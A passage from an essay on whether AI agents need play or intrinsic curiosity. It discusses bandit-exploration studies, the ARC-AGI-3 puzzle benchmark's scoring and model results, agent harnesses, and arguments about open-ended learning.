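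The usual test is a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payouts. The player has to try every lever enough to find the best one without wasting too many pulls on the others. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models choosing among three or five levers often settled early on one that was not the best when the instructions did not mention exploring. Instructions to explore helped, but the models still struggled when the payout rates were close.

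Some of that difficulty comes from the problem itself. To tell a lever that pays 60% of the time from one that pays 40%, a player needs about 48 pulls of each before the gap is twice its standard error. If the rates are 75% and 25%, about 6 pulls of each are enough. Settling early is a worse mistake in the first case and harder to avoid.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tested language models on exploration and exploitation separately. The models were good at suggesting what to try. When there were too many possible answers to test them all, a model proposed a short list and an ordinary bandit algorithm chose among them, which worked far better than a method without a language model. The models were weaker at using results. Given a record of past choices and payoffs, they picked the best option in small problems but did worse as the problems grew.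 This fits the idea that exploration depends on prior knowledge. A model trained on a lot of text can guess which options are worth trying, but it doesn't keep careful statistics.

Training can supply the statistics. *EVOLvE* (2024) had models imitate a standard method that chooses the lever with the highest value of

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that lever. Suppose one lever has paid 60 times in 100 pulls and another has paid twice in 5. The first gets 0.6 + 0.31 = 0.91 and the second 0.4 + 1.36 = 1.76, so the method tries the second lever again, because five pulls say little about it. After this training, small models explored better than larger ones that had not had it, and they carried the habit over to new kinds of problem.

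The models learned to investigate by copying examples, with no intrinsic reward, which counts against the premise that nothing simpler will do. These tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the models' mistakes are weak evidence of what current models can do. Bandit problems also leave out most of what matters in exploring a new toy, because the player already knows which actions exist and what counts as success.

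### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize foundation built ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games published in March 2026, to remove that help. At each step, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal moves. Nobody tells it what the squares represent, what the moves do or how to win. Later levels combine the same mechanisms into harder puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, an agent has to use "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues" to decide what to aim for. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had predicted that the games would require new capabilities, including exploration.

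*Schema* (2026) sets out the scoring. For a game with L levels, of which the agent finishes the first k, the score is the smaller of

Σ_{l≤k} l / Σ_{l≤L} l  and  Σ_{l≤k} l · min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²) / Σ_{l≤L} l

where h_l is the number of moves in the human baseline for level l, from people playing for the first time, and a_l is the number the agent took. Suppose a game has three levels, with human baselines of 20, 30 and 40 moves, and the agent takes 10, 30 and 80. It gets 1.15 for the first level, 1 for the second and 0.25 for the third. Later levels count for more, so its score is (1 · 1.15 + 2 · 1 + 3 · 0.25) / 6 = 65%. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level.

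At the launch in March, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100% and the best AI systems 0.26%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on the foundation's unpublished games. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9% in its best run. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores of newer models as of December.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
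|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves its internal reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it becomes too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no leading model got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its earlier reasoning was available.

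The model was the same in both cases, so part of what it had lacked was a memory of its own experiments, which a new drive would not have supplied. Without that memory, an agent can forget why it pressed a button and have to investigate the button again.

### What the agents do in the games

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a small set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. On 96% of levels, it used fewer moves than the median person tested. In the standard setup, giving the model more time to reason raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because it finished the games in fewer moves. It evidently did much of its exploring by reasoning rather than by making moves.

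Other teams built this kind of exploration into the software around a model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model first decides which squares belong together as objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each move changes the objects, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the published games with this software and 13.33% without it.

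*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a freely available model that could run on a single graphics card. The agent tests its guesses about a game's rules with short batches of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder did not train it on the test games or give it a learned method of exploring. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

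These agents come closer to what Ady and colleagues mean by specific curiosity than agents that seek information gain do. The researchers argue that curiosity needs an "inostensible concept", a thing the learner knows it does not know, such as how a dark stain in a novel got on the wall. The learner can think about the missing answer and plan how to get it. An untested guess about what a blue square does serves the same purpose, because the agent can choose moves that would settle it. But unlike readers of mysteries, these agents do not seek out puzzles for their own sake.

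The saved scripts are also a small repertoire of skills, so an agent with a single aim acquired both knowledge and skills. This is the strongest evidence against the premise that each needs its own reward.

Some of the scores are weaker evidence than they appear. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) found that unintelligent strategies can get through all 25 of the published games. Ten needed only a single blind step, and eight needed only one move repeated 50 to 200 times. Liew's random agent scored zero on these games, so it is unclear how much such tricks could raise a score, but results on the published games deserve some suspicion. Zeng and colleagues also replayed the games on which a model had scored below 80 and kept the better result. The scores in the table are not affected by the weakness of the published games, because the foundation ran those tests on games it has not published.

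A more basic limit is that the test penalizes play. An agent that used five times as many moves as the human baseline, as a child might by going round a spiral path repeatedly, would get 4% of the credit for that level. A model that acted on a strong urge to play would score badly, and one that suppressed the urge would look the same as one without it. A perfect score shows that an agent can investigate without being playful. Such an agent would be unlike Hutt's children, who kept ringing the bell when they had nothing left to find out. The difference matters to a psychologist who wants a model of childhood, but not to someone who only wants an agent that can win the game.

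The games also don't test whether an agent can choose its own goals, despite the paper's mention of "intrinsic drive". Each game has a winning condition that its designer chose, and the agent has to discover it, which is a different ability from deciding what is worth doing.

### Skills that nobody assigns

Today's agents became capable mainly through human data and assigned tasks, and little in their training resembles play. Yet they have solved problems well beyond puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Faisal also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. These results would be very hard to explain if play were necessary for solving hard new problems.

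One reply is that the models depended on human play rather than their own. People wrote down what they had learned by tinkering, joking, building and taking things apart, and a model trained on their writing learns the results. This may well be true, but if it is, human data is the easier substitute for an agent's own play that the argument says does not exist.

The better reply concerns knowledge and skills that nobody has written down. Edward Hughes and colleagues state their position in the title of a 2024 paper, *Open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence*. On this view, human data can take an agent roughly as far as people have gone, and assigned tasks can take it as far as someone can think of tasks to assign. To keep acquiring new skills beyond that point, an agent has to find its own next step, as agents with self-chosen goals do.

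The proofs show that agents trained on human data can find answers that people don't already have. They don't show that these agents can come up with new questions, since mathematicians had posed the problems long before. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team made a similar distinction, crediting AI with the ability to work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. The foundation plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones.

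A supporter of assigned tasks can reply that people could also assign an agent to choose its own questions. A developer can ask a model to invent a thousand challenges, discard those that are too easy or impossible, and train on the rest. Such an agent would practise goals that no person chose, but it would do so because it was instructed to and not for the sake of the activity, so by Hutt's standard of motive it would be working rather than playing. If this work builds the same skills as play, an agent needs the variety that play produces but not the drive to play. However, as with the robots guided by GPT-4's judgements, a model that learned from people might not invent challenges very different from the ones people already set.

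Robots may be the first artificial agents to run short of substitutes for play. Writing can explain how to spin a top but does not convey how hard to twist, and people have recorded far less about touch and force than about mathematics. Instead of playing, a robot could copy human movements or practise assigned tasks in simulation. The free-play experiments with blocks show that the kind of play matters, but they did not compare their robots with robots trained in either of these ways, so they do not show that play works better.

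A direct test would give two copies of the same agent the same amount of computing and practice time. One would practise tasks set by people or another model, and the other would set its own goals. Both would then attempt new tasks written by people who had no part in either training programme. If the agent that set its own goals learned the new tasks faster, this would show that play makes learning more efficient. To show that play is necessary, the gap would have to remain however much assigned practice the other agent received. A third copy, rewarded only for gaining information, would show whether investigation was enough.
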